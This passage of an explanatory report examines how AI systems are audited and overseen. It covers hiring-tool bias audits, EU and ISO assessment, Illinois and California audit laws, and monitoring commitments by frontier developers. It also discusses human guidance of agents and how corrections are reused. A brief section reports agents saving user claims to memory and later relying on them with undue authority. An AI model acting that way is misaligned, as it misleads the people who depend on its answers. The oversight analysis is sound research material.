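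The main measure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The women's impact ratio is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. This is exactly at the threshold of the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb under which US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact.

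The ratio is unstable for small groups. In a worked example in the city's rule, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, which gives them a ratio of 0.789. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been 0.90. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids such jumps, but employers then don't have to publish ratios for the smallest groups.

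Missing data cause a bigger problem. Suppose another 20 applicants in the example with 100 men and 100 women didn't state their sex. If all 20 were women, the tool selected between 40 and 60 of 120 women, and their impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1. Gerchick and colleagues applied this method to published audits, 83% of which lacked the race or sex of some applicants. Where they could calculate a range, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. They acknowledge that the applicants with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. If those applicants resembled the rest, the figure would be 28%.

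Their collection contains 116 audits that employers, vendors and auditors published by early November 2024. In 53% of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. About 16% of the audit reports used test data instead of records of real applicants, and some auditors produced the scores with a random number function. Employers may also pool their data with data from other companies that use the same tool, so readers often couldn't tell how much of an audit concerned the employer that posted it.

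A low impact ratio doesn't breach Local Law 144, because the law sets no minimum. In another example in the city's rule, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit" and Asian women have a ratio of 0.33. An employer could publish that result and keep using the tool without violating this law. Other laws against discrimination still apply, so an employer with a bad result has a reason to hide it.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) studied how many employers publish their audits. In the autumn of 2023, 155 students searched for audit reports and notices to candidates from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had published both. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell University graduates, and the students couldn't see notices that employers sent by email.

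Many employers may have published no audit because they decided that the law didn't apply to them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those of people. An employer can therefore claim to be exempt because a recruiter gives other factors at least as much weight as the tool's score. Of the 26 employers that answered follow-up questions, 23 said that the law didn't apply. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", since outsiders can't tell whether an employer without a published audit has broken the law. As with the data protection rules for automated decisions, an organisation can avoid scrutiny by saying that a person is involved in the decision, and nobody has to check what that person does.

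The published audits may also be the more favorable ones. Only 9 of the 386 ratios in the reports that Wright and colleagues found were below 0.8. In interviews for a companion study, people who work in the audit industry said that many hiring tools fall below that threshold, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Gerchick and colleagues' 53% is consistent with the 9 in 386 because it counts audits with at least one low ratio, and one audit can contain dozens of ratios.

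Employers pay for these audits, but the software usually belongs to a vendor, so neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the model or its training data. Noncompliant employers can face penalties of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. Enforcement has depended on complaints, and the New York State Comptroller found in December 2025 that the complaint system barely worked. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department responsible for the law.

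The Comptroller's staff also repeated the department's review of 32 companies' published audits. The department had found one case of non-compliance, but the staff found at least 17 potential cases. Although these were only potential breaches, a gap this wide shows that the department's check was much too weak. The department hadn't used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. It has since agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

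The law has made some information public, and one employer told Wright and colleagues that it had chosen not to use such tools for jobs in New York City. But the published audits don't show whether discrimination has fallen. Wright and colleagues would extend the law to every tool that scores or ranks candidates, however the employer claims to use it, which would close the main loophole. Like Gerchick and colleagues, they also favour a central repository of audits, so that employers couldn't quietly replace or remove a bad result.

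### EU conformity assessment and ISO certification

Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act's 2024 text, providers of most systems listed in Annex III, including those for recruitment and public benefits, carry out the conformity assessment themselves. They check their quality management system, technical documentation and design process against the Act's requirements. They pay for the assessment and have full access to the system and its records, but no outsider has to confirm the result, so it lacks the independence of a compliance audit. A provider that finds a failure must correct it before selling the system. If it misses one, a national market surveillance authority can later order it to correct or withdraw the system.

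For some systems, a notified body, an organisation that a member state has designated to check products against EU rules, carries out the assessment. Providers of biometric systems must use one if they haven't fully applied recognised technical standards, and can choose a self-check if they have. AI in products such as medical devices goes through the product's existing approval procedure. When a notified body assesses a biometric system, the provider pays it and gives it access to the documentation and the training and test data. The body can run its own tests and, if other means aren't enough, examine the trained model. It can refuse to issue a certificate, or suspend or withdraw one later.

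Organisations can also seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems. These systems are the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and checks an organisation uses to manage its AI. The standard is voluntary unless a customer or regulator insists on it. The organisation pays a certification body, whose auditors read documents, interview staff and sample records. An organisation that doesn't correct a serious failure can be refused the certificate or lose it. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certification bodies, such as the competence of their auditors.

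An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation manages AI and doesn't guarantee that any particular system makes good decisions. The insurer could hold one even if the example agent got 3% of claims wrong, provided the insurer had identified the errors, assessed the risk and followed its own procedure for dealing with them. A claimant who sees the certificate might reasonably expect a stronger assurance.

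### Audit laws in Illinois and California

In July 2026, Illinois enacted SB 315, which requires independent audits of the companies that develop the most advanced AI models. According to Cooley (2026), its most significant duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and it covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each of these large developers must retain an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act and assesses its internal controls. To do this properly, the auditor needs more than published documents.

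Much of that compliance concerns the developer's own plans. According to DLA Piper (2026), developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and then comply with it. If an auditor checks only whether developers followed their frameworks, one that promised little will pass more easily than one that made strict, testable commitments. New York City's law has a similar weakness, since employers can comply with it regardless of their impact ratios.

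The developer pays the auditor, who must have no financial interest in the company, according to a summary by the technology distributor Carahsoft. Within 30 days, a summary and a redacted report must be published and sent to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General. Only the Attorney General can enforce the Act, with fines of up to $1 million for a first breach and up to $3 million for later ones. For a company with revenue above $500 million, a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of its annual revenue. Such a company may worry more about having to publish a bad report.

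California chose a voluntary scheme. According to Senator Jerry McNerney's office, SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets up independent verification organisations to assess AI systems. The bill's sponsor describes it as the first law of its kind in the country. CIO Dive reports that a companion bill, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Governor Gavin Newsom signed both bills in September 2026.

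A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier version of SB 813 describes two kinds of audit. One checks whether a system complies with state law, and the other compares it with an advanced safety standard. A 2025 California Legislature analysis of AB 1405 lists cases in which auditors could disclose a client's information, such as in response to a subpoena or a regulator's official inquiry. Limits on disclosure affect auditors' access, because a company is more likely to open its files to an auditor who must keep them confidential.

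The registry should make it easier to identify a competent auditor, and a state agency will oversee the verification organisations. But companies that volunteer will presumably pay for their own assessments, and a company that expects to fail can decline to take part, so California may get less information about the developers it is most concerned about.

### Outside evaluators at AI developers

Six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, made a broader but unenforceable promise on 29 September 2026, when they and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control. Each company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an external auditor or evaluator checks it again, and an independent committee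 of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

Under the US AI accord, each company hires its own auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord sets no common auditor or single testing method, so how much an auditor can see will depend largely on the terms the company agrees to. A bad report goes to the board committee, but no regulator can fine a company for breaking the accord.

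CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that, at a meeting on 3 December 2026, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of that month. They committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. Some auditors may therefore be hired a month before the company has settled the criteria they will use.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also pledged to accept embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within the company. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026 and committed Anthropic to it. Sam Altman then promised that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator present during a model's training could notice a problem months before an annual auditor would. But someone who works beside the developers every day may come to share their assumptions. The arrangement's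 value will depend on who pays the evaluators, what they can access without asking permission, and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes. The pledges are voluntary, so a company that breaks one may damage its reputation but won't be fined for it.

Audit arrangements vary so much that the word "audited" alone tells a reader very little. An auditor who read the example agent's approval policy and interviewed two managers could sign the same one-line conclusion as an auditor who matched every payment with the bank's records and had 1,000 decisions repeated. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Miles Brundage and others, 2026) addresses this by proposing AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much assurance an audit provides. It proposes that auditors examine the whole organisation as well as its models, with deep, secure and timely access to information, and that assurance continue as risks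 change instead of relying on a single inspection.

A higher level of assurance costs more and exposes more confidential material, so the risk has to justify it. The insurer might need bank records and repeated decisions for its claims agent but only a document check for an agent that books meeting rooms. Stating the level would let claimants and regulators know which kind of audit they were relying on.

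Greater access won't help much if the auditor is afraid of losing the client. *Frontier AI Auditing* discusses the risks of having the audited company pay, along with alternatives. In an experiment published in 2013, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested one possible remedy on polluting factories in India. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories cut their pollution. A state could do the same for AI by charging developers a fee and choosing the auditors itself, whereas Illinois leaves each developer to hire its own.

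## Guiding an agent's decisions during a task

In decision refinement, a person guides an agent during a task to get a better result, whereas an auditor's findings come too late to change the cases examined. This guidance may have nothing to do with compliance. For example, a traveller may find a holiday plan boring even though it stays within budget and breaks no rules.

Guidance succeeds if it improves the result enough to justify the person's time. To judge this, an organisation must compare the result with what the agent would have produced alone, which is difficult because people seldom do the same task twice.

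### Six forms of guidance in one task

In another invented scenario, an analyst at the insurer wants to know which kinds of claim the example agent most often gets wrong. She gives the job to a second agent, which can write and run code. Claims handlers have already redone 1,000 of the example agent's decisions, 500 from the riskiest 1,000 claims and 500 from the other 9,000.

To clarify the goal, the coding agent first asks whether "wrong" means decisions that claimants overturned on appeal or decisions the handlers disagreed with. She chooses the handlers' verdicts, because claimants rarely contest an overpayment.

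Next, she edits the plan. The agent proposes to calculate an error rate for each kind of claim and rank them. The analyst knows that risky claims make up half of the sample but only a tenth of the caseload, so she adds a step to weight the two groups by their share of the caseload, as an auditor would. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that supports this kind of editing. The prototype lists the steps of its plan in plain language, and the user can rewrite them directly or ask for changes in a message. The agent starts work only when the user accepts the plan.

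Some kinds of claim appear only four or five times in the sample, and the agent then offers either to combine them or to list them separately with wide margins of error. The analyst chooses to combine them because she wants to use the results to plan training for reviewers and wouldn't design a course around such rare claims.

While running its code, the agent drops claims that the claimants later withdrew, because the field for the final outcome is blank. She pauses the agent and tells it to restore them, since the example agent had decided those claims too. Magentic-UI also lets users pause it at any point. Four of the 12 people who tried it also wanted to change a completed step and rerun the task from there.

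The analyst takes over when the agent needs policy records behind a login it shouldn't have. She downloads the file and hands the task back. She also has to tell the agent what she changed, or it will continue with outdated information about the task. Magentic-UI's interface reminds users to do this.

Finally, she revises the output. The agent wrote that storm damage causes errors, but storm claims also tend to lack documents. She can't tell from the data whether the damage or the missing documents cause the errors, so she writes only that errors are more common in storm claims.

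Guidance usually causes the least rework when it is given at the start. If the analyst noticed only in the final draft that the agent had used appeals to define errors, the agent would have to redo nearly all of its work, whereas a misworded sentence takes a minute to fix. But people can't settle everything in advance. Most of Magentic-UI's 12 users changed the plan while the agent was working, with varying success, and one complained that the agent stuck to its original idea after she had added an option.

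### When an agent should ask

An agent should ask a question when the expected loss from guessing exceeds the cost of interrupting the person. Let q be the probability that the agent's best guess is wrong, L the loss if it is, and k the cost of the interruption. The agent should ask when

qL > k.

Suppose a wrong guess would take the analyst 2 hours to fix, and answering a question takes her 6 minutes, including the time to get back to her work. The agent should ask if it has more than a 5% chance of being wrong. If a wrong guess would take her only 5 minutes to fix, as with a badly chosen chart colour, the agent shouldn't ask even if it is certain to choose badly.

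This condition assumes that the person always answers correctly. If she is wrong with probability u, the condition becomes (q − u)L > k. An analyst who is wrong 10% of the time is worth asking only if the agent's chance of being wrong is above 15%.

Questions also take less of a person's time when the agent groups them. If the analyst needs 5 minutes to return to her other work and 1 minute to answer each question, three questions take 18 minutes of her time if asked separately and 8 if asked together. Two of Magentic-UI's users said they would prefer to receive questions together. However, delaying a question may lead to more rework if the agent keeps building on its guess in the meantime.

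The hardest quantity to estimate is q, because an agent that has misunderstood a task may have no sign that anything is wrong. Mozannar and colleagues instructed Magentic-UI to try its other tools before asking the user for help. They say they arrived at this instruction by trying out the system, because they had no reliable signal for when to interrupt. The rule suits visible obstacles, such as a web page that won't load, better than misunderstandings, since an agent can complete the wrong task without encountering an obstacle. Five of the 12 users wanted more clarifying questions when a request was vague.

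### Scoring an agent's questions

A tester can score an agent's questions by precision and recall. Precision is the share of its questions that were needed, and recall is the share of the needed questions that it asked. A question is needed if the agent would guess wrongly without asking it. Suppose an agent faces 100 choices in a set of test tasks and would guess wrongly on 20 of them. The table compares five hypothetical agents, assuming that each question takes 6 minutes of the user's time and every answer is correct.

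| Agent's behaviour | Questions asked | Needed questions among them | Precision | Recall | Total cost if a wrong guess loses 2 hours | Total cost if a wrong guess loses 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks at every choice | 100 | 20 | 20% | 100% | 10 hours | 10 hours |
| Over-asks | 60 | 19 | 32% | 95% | 8 hours | 6.3 hours |
| Asks in moderation | 20 | 15 | 75% | 75% | 12 hours | 3.7 hours |
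| Under-asks | 5 | 5 | 100% | 25% | 30.5 hours | 5.5 hours |
| Never asks | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0% | 40 hours | 6.7 hours |

Testers often combine precision and recall into F1, their harmonic mean. The moderate agent has the highest F1, at 0.75, against 0.48 for the agent that over-asks and 0.40 for the one that under-asks. Yet the agent that over-asks wastes the least time when each wrong guess loses 2 hours. F1 weights needless and missed questions equally, although a missed question in this case wastes 20 times as much time. Testers should therefore report precision and recall separately, along with the time each kind of error wastes in the task.

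Low precision can even be a sign of good judgement. If a question is worth asking at a 5% risk of error, an agent that asks at exactly that risk would have guessed correctly 19 times out of 20. But asking too many questions may also make the answers worse. If people stop reading questions carefully, as they do with permission prompts, u rises and each question helps less.

To calculate recall, the tester has to know which questions the agent needed to ask. One way is to take a fully specified task, remove a detail that changes the correct result, and see whether the agent asks for it. Anthropic found that Claude Code asks for clarification more often on complex tasks, but the number of questions doesn't show whether it asks about the right things.

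### Experiments with simulated users

Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI on 162 tasks from GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches, files or code. In this part of their research, a language model played the user instead of a person. The simulated user commented on the agent's plan, helped when asked, and supplied a final answer if the agent didn't produce one.

Running on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the agent completed 30.3% of the tasks on its own. It completed 42.6% with a simulated user running on o4-mini, a stronger model. It did best, at 51.9%, when the simulated user ran on GPT-4o but had a human-written plan for each task. Humans score about 92% on GAIA.

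The gain with the informed user was 21.6 percentage points, but not all of it came from guidance. This user supplied the final answer itself in 18% of tasks. The written plans often contained the correct answer, and the user also revealed it in about 6% of the tasks that the agent answered. Together, these cases could account for the whole gain, although some of the user's answers were presumably wrong.

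The stronger user had no written plan, so its help depended more on reasoning. But when Mozannar and colleagues ran the whole agent on o4-mini without a user, it scored 42.5% on a different set of GAIA questions. An organisation might therefore have gained as much by using the better model throughout.

The agent also missed many chances to get help. With the informed user, it failed 48% of the tasks but asked for help in only 10%, so it failed at least 38% of the tasks without asking. Its recall was therefore probably low.

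Mozannar and colleagues regard the results as a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real people can step in without being asked. But real people also get distracted, make mistakes and rarely have a written solution to hand, so this is doubtful. Their separate study with 12 real users did not include a comparison without guidance. In that study, one person noticed that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website and decided to trust it anyway.

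### Experiments with real people

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) compared real people working with an agent against an agent working alone. In 150 sessions, 99 people worked with a GPT-4o agent to plan trips, analyse tables of data or write the related-work section of a research paper. They preferred the joint result in 86% of the travel sessions, 74% of the data sessions and 66% of the writing sessions. With only 50 sessions per task, the 95% confidence interval for writing runs from 53% to 79%, so the benefit there may be small.

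The autonomous agent received only the user's first request, while the people in the joint sessions could later explain what they wanted. The comparison therefore combines the effect of guidance with the effect of knowing more about the task.

Guiding the agent was also hard work. Shao and colleagues found communication failures in 65% of the sessions, such as an agent that didn't tell the user it had finished. In 40%, the agent lost track of the situation, for example by repeating a question the user had already answered. Satisfaction was lowest for writing, at 3.06 out of 5, because many users had firm views on how to organise the papers and had to give instructions step by step.

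People wanted to work on the task directly as well as send messages. Between 21% and 32% of their actions were direct edits to the shared document or notebook. Professional travel planners and data analysts also tried a version in which the person and the agent had to take turns. For both travel planning and data analysis, 70% of the 20 participants preferred the version in which both could act at any time.

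Shao and colleagues ran further tests with a simulated user that had hidden preferences and gave each team 30 steps to finish. They scored quality only for finished work, which favours teams that often fail to finish. In travel planning with the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the autonomous agent delivered 99% of its plans, with an average score of 0.577 out of 1. A basic collaborative agent scored 0.653 but delivered only 68%. If undelivered plans count as zero, the averages become 0.57 for the autonomous agent and 0.44 for the collaborative one.

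A better design recovered most of the lost deliveries. Before each move, this agent decided whether to act, send a message or wait. With Claude, it delivered 94% of its plans and averaged 0.64, counting undelivered plans as zero. But with GPT-4o, the same design averaged 0.49, slightly below the autonomous agent's 0.52. The real participants delivered a result in every session, which Shao and colleagues attribute to people making sure the task was completed.

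### Guidance in everyday use

Companies that run agents can study far more sessions than these experiments did, but usually without a comparison group. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people. It has no sessions run without a person to compare them with. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change.

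Claude read the records and rated how much each user knew about the task. An accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert if she specified exactly which accounting rules a program had to enforce. A session counted as a "verified success" if Claude judged that the user had succeeded and found at least one firm sign of it, such as a passed test. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28 to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. The comparison adjusted for the type of work, its estimated value, the subject, the month and whether the user worked in software.

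Experts also recovered more often when a session ran into trouble, with 15% of their troubled sessions ending in verified success, compared with 4% of novices'. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions, while everyone else abandoned 5 to 7%. Most of the improvement in overall success came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject may be enough to guide an agent well.

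Part of this gap may come from the way Claude rated the sessions. Its expertise ratings took into account what users asked Claude to check, and its success ratings took into account whether tests passed. An expert who asks for tests is therefore more likely to have a verified success than a novice whose untested program works equally well. Anthropic also did not know whether people went on to use the code. Because the study has no sessions without guidance, it shows at most that some people guide Claude better than others.

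OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, examines how the company's own researchers use agents. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person an estimated 4 to 8 hours. An automated classifier judged whether the tasks had succeeded. OpenAI concludes that agents still require significant steering. But an intervention may also express a preference or repeat something the agent was about to do, and OpenAI does not report how agents performed on the same tasks without interventions. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, warn against treating every intervention as evidence that a system isn't agentic.

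The November update to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that the rate at which agents succeed on their own rose from 13% in March to 35% in October for tasks of 4 to 8 hours, and from 23% to 46% for tasks of 2 to 4 hours. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that part of the increase may reflect changes in which tasks researchers delegate. People may have rescued fewer than the remaining 65% of the 4-to-8-hour tasks in October, because some may have failed even with help.

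How much guidance agents need depends on the task. According to OpenAI, they succeed without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs, but 25% of the time when writing the software that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks complete can contain mistakes requiring substantial human correction. A user who waits for the agent to ask for help would miss those mistakes.

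### Expert guidance in drug-safety testing

Most users can explain what they want, but some tasks also require specialist knowledge that the agent lacks. *Potential Role of Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Toxicologic Pathology* (Rajpoot, Haworth and colleagues, 2026) describes how experts could supply that knowledge in drug-safety testing. Toxicologic pathologists examine tissue from animals that have received a test drug and judge whether the drug harmed them. In the proposed system, agents would gather the data, look for patterns, find similar cases and draft the report, which the pathologist would correct and approve. The paper grew out of a discussion hosted by Histofy, an AI pathology company, and contains no measured results, so it doesn't show how much the pathologist's input would help.

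Suppose a lesion appears in 3 of 10 treated rats and 1 of 10 untreated rats. If the drug had no effect, at least 3 of the 4 affected rats would be in the treated group about 29% of the time, so the counts alone can't show whether the drug caused the lesion. The pathologist has to judge whether the lesion is background, meaning that it also occurs without the drug. She may recognise it from untreated animals whose tissue she examined under the microscope in earlier studies. Rajpoot and colleagues point out that most organisations have no system for searching past studies by type of lesion. An agent can't look up the pathologist's experience if it exists only in her memory.

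The pathologist can also make the report worse. Rajpoot and colleagues note that pathologists differ in their reasoning and may overlook subtle findings under time pressure. If the pathologist wrongly tells the agent that a lesion is background, it may search for similar harmless cases and add them to the report, which would make the wrong conclusion more convincing to readers.

When only two answers are possible, following the expert helps if she is right in more than half of the cases where she and the agent disagree. Her accuracy where they agree is irrelevant. How often she is right when they disagree can vary widely with which cases she reviews. When the example agent's reviewers check only the riskiest 1,000 claims, about 88% of their changes are right, but when they check everything, only 38% are.

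Good advice can still fail if the agent handles it badly. In Collaborative Gym's data-analysis tests, a GPT-4o agent scored 0.408 alone and 0.311 with a simulated user, counting only finished work. A version of the agent that decided when to act, write or wait scored 0.434 with the same kind of user. The tests used 110 tasks, so chance could explain some of the difference, but the user's knowledge alone did not guarantee a better result.

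### Extra information or human judgement?

Some of these gains may come mainly from the information people supply rather than from their judgement. In the Magentic-UI experiment, the most helpful simulated user ran on the same model as the agent, so superior reasoning can't explain its effect. Its main advantage was the written plan. In Collaborative Gym, the people knew their own preferences, which the autonomous agent had no way to ask about.

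An experiment could separate the effect of information from that of live guidance by giving the same tasks to three agents. An uninformed agent would receive only the original request. A briefed agent would also start with a written list of every relevant fact users had revealed in earlier guided sessions. A guided agent would work with a live user. If they completed 30%, 48% and 52% of the tasks, respectively, information would account for 18 percentage points of the improvement and live guidance for 4. Neither Magentic-UI nor Collaborative Gym tested a briefed agent.

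If most of the gain comes from information, the organisation should write that information down. The insurer could record that half of the handlers' sample came from risky claims, so that later agents could weight the sample correctly without the analyst's help. A drug company could build a searchable archive of lesions from untreated animals. Either would save experts from answering the same question repeatedly.

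A better brief can't replace all guidance, because people often don't know what to include until they see the agent's work. The analyst had no reason to mention withdrawn claims before the agent dropped them. Noticing that they were missing, and that this mattered, took judgement as well as information. Other choices depend on the user's purpose. The agent couldn't have worked out from the claims alone whether to combine the rare ones, because that depended on what the analyst planned to do with the report.

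## Using human corrections to improve an agent

The analyst corrected one report when she made the coding agent restore the withdrawn claims. Unless someone stores that correction, the agent may drop the same kind of claim next month, and she will have to notice the omission again. *Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) says that organisations mostly discard such interventions, although some reuse them as training data.

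Some corrections should apply only to the current task. The analyst combined the rare kinds of claim because she was planning a training course, but a fraud team might need them listed separately. *MindMemOS* (2026), a memory system for agents, leaves such corrections out of long-term storage and stores others with the conditions under which they apply.

A correction can outlive its task in five ways, listed here from lightest to heaviest:

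| Route | What the organisation stores | What changes | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction or note | The correction in words, with its source and scope | The text the agent reads before it works | Edit or delete the text |
| Rule | A condition, an action and the name of whoever approved them | Software outside the model alters or blocks matching outputs | Switch the rule off, or restore the earlier set of rules |
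| Test case | The original file, the right answer and the reason for it | What developers check before a release (the agent stays the same) | Remove the test |
| Training on corrected examples | The agent's input and the corrected output | The model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour | Go back to the earlier model, or retrain without the example |
| Training on preferences | Two outputs for the same input, and which one a person preferred | Usually a separate scoring model, then the agent's weights | Go back to the earlier versions, or retrain without the comparison |

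### Notes, rules and test cases

Agents often fail to follow written notes. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 19 coding tasks built from real sessions in which users had corrected an agent, leaving the users' preferences out of the task descriptions. The models satisfied an average of 31.6% of the preferences without any reminder and 55.0% when given all the rules. Compliance reached 70.1% when the rules also specified when they applied and software checked the agent's work against them. The test had only 29 checks, so these figures are uncertain. Instructions can also backfire. When Zavattari and colleagues used a prompt to discourage needless questions, their simulated overseer's workload increased.

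A stored note can also preserve a mistake. In *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used simulated users to make claims to a personal agent, then asked the agent related questions in a new chat where it could see only its own notes. Its answers relied on the claim in 68.1% of runs where it had saved the claim and in 35.6% of runs where it had not. The agent chose what to save, so some of this gap may exist because it saved claims it already tended to accept. In 38.8% of runs, the agent recorded the claim with more authority than the user had given it.

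Telling the agent that a note is wrong may not be enough to undo the note's effect. In tests on one model, Mao and colleagues found that editing the note worked better than correcting the agent in conversation, but in one of the two agent frameworks, editing only reduced the failure rate from 36.3% to 30.3%. Some failures would have happened without any note. If a reviewer tells the example agent that a repair firm overcharges, the note should therefore record who said so and about which claim, so that someone can check it later.

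Rules are harder for the agent to ignore because separate software applies them. Suppose the example agent refuses theft claims unless the claimant told the police within 24 hours, but the insurer now allows 72. Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Gym*, describe a system from Google Cloud that could turn a claims expert's correction into a rule:

1. The expert explains the mistake in ordinary language.
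2. A language model drafts a condition that picks out theft claims the agent refused although the claimant reported the theft within 72 hours.
3. Software checks that the condition matches the expert's case, then runs it on a sample of past cases to find unintended matches. The language model can revise the condition up to three times.
4. The expert approves, revises or rejects the rule, with a warning if unintended matches remain.
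5. The system backs up the existing rules and saves the new one with the approver's name, the date and the cases it was written for.

The system keeps the agent's original output alongside the corrected one. Omran and colleagues say that these checks guarantee a correct rule, but checking only a sample of cases can't guarantee this. If a rule wrongly affects 1% of cases, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of including none of them. The paper reports no accuracy results. It recommends building frequent corrections into the agent and retiring the rules that made them, but the system doesn't yet automate this.

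The theft claim should also become a test case, so that developers notice if a later version repeats the mistake. They shouldn't train the agent on it, because the agent could then pass the test by reproducing that one answer.

### Training on corrected examples

The simplest kind of training is imitation. Developers collect inputs and corrected outputs, then adjust the model's weights until it produces similar outputs. The training can generalise to cases that no written rule covers, but it can also change behaviour that the corrections were not meant to affect.

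Zavattari and colleagues studied five small models that asked users for clarification when a request was already clear. A rule-based program supplied the corrections in place of a human overseer, and human annotators largely agreed with its verdicts. On one model, all three runs of training on these corrections damaged behaviour that the training was supposed to preserve, and the training also caused a new failure. A more targeted change to the weights avoided this. But ordinary imitation worked better than the targeted change on three other models, and neither of the researchers' two rules for predicting the better method held up.

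Developers should test an agent for lost abilities after each round of training, and try simpler fixes before training it. Zavattari and colleagues initially planned to study agents that repeated questions the user had already answered. The agents stopped doing this when the software showed them their own previous question, so no training was necessary.

### DAgger and compounding errors

Imitation has a further weakness in tasks with many steps. Suppose experienced handlers record how they process a claim in 20 steps, and developers train an agent on the recordings. At step 4, the agent wrongly marks an invoice as a duplicate. None of the handlers made that mistake, so the recordings don't show how to recover from it, and the agent may make further mistakes. This mismatch between the situations in the training data and those the agent meets is called covariate shift.

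*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains how mistakes can compound when a learner imitates an expert. If the learner errs with probability ε per step in the situations the expert encounters, its expected number of mistakes over T steps can grow in proportion to T²ε. The learner has T opportunities to make a first mistake, and each one can lead to mistakes at every later step. If the learner recovers immediately, the number grows only in proportion to Tε.

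With a 1% error rate and no recovery, a 20-step task contains about 2 bad steps on average, and a 40-step task about 7.2. With immediate recovery, the averages are 0.2 and 0.4.

Their method, DAgger (short for Dataset Aggregation), gives the learner examples of recovery:

1. The expert demonstrates the task, and developers train a first version of the learner.
2. The learner attempts the task, including whatever mistakes it makes.
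3. For each situation the learner reached, the expert labels the action they would have taken there.
4. Developers add these labels to all the earlier data, retrain the learner and return to step 2. At the end, they keep the version that performs best on validation data.

Under the paper's assumptions, this limits the learner's extra cost compared with the expert to about uTε plus a constant. Here ε is the best available learner's error rate on the situations reached during training, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately. When an expert can repair any mistake in a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to T. But if one mistake can ruin the rest of the task, u can be as large as T, and the advantage over plain imitation disappears. DAgger therefore can't replace an approval gate for irreversible payments.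 *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, also cautions that the theory doesn't guarantee performance with limited data.

### When the expert takes over

In DAgger, the expert may label actions without controlling the system. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) points out that this can be unsafe in a moving car, and that people give worse labels when the car doesn't seem to respond to their steering. In HG-DAgger, the expert takes control when necessary, and developers train the system on what the expert does. This method outperformed both DAgger and plain imitation in simulated and real driving tests.

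The timing of a human takeover affects what the agent can learn from it. *TimelyDAgger* (2026), a method in which the robot asks for help, treats timing as a key factor in data quality. If a claims handler takes over too late, the examples may show the agent how to fix a bad file but not how to avoid creating one. If the handler takes over too early, the agent may never reach the situation it needs to learn about.

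Recent work applies these methods to language-model agents that fix software bugs. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) had a student model begin each task and a stronger model take over at a random point. They trained the student only on the stronger model's part, and only when the final code passed its tests. At two model sizes, the resulting agents solved 14% and 13% more problems, in relative terms, than agents trained by plain imitation. The method lacks DAgger's theoretical guarantee. It also needed a further filter, because some runs that passed the tests contained long repetitive loops that made the student worse.

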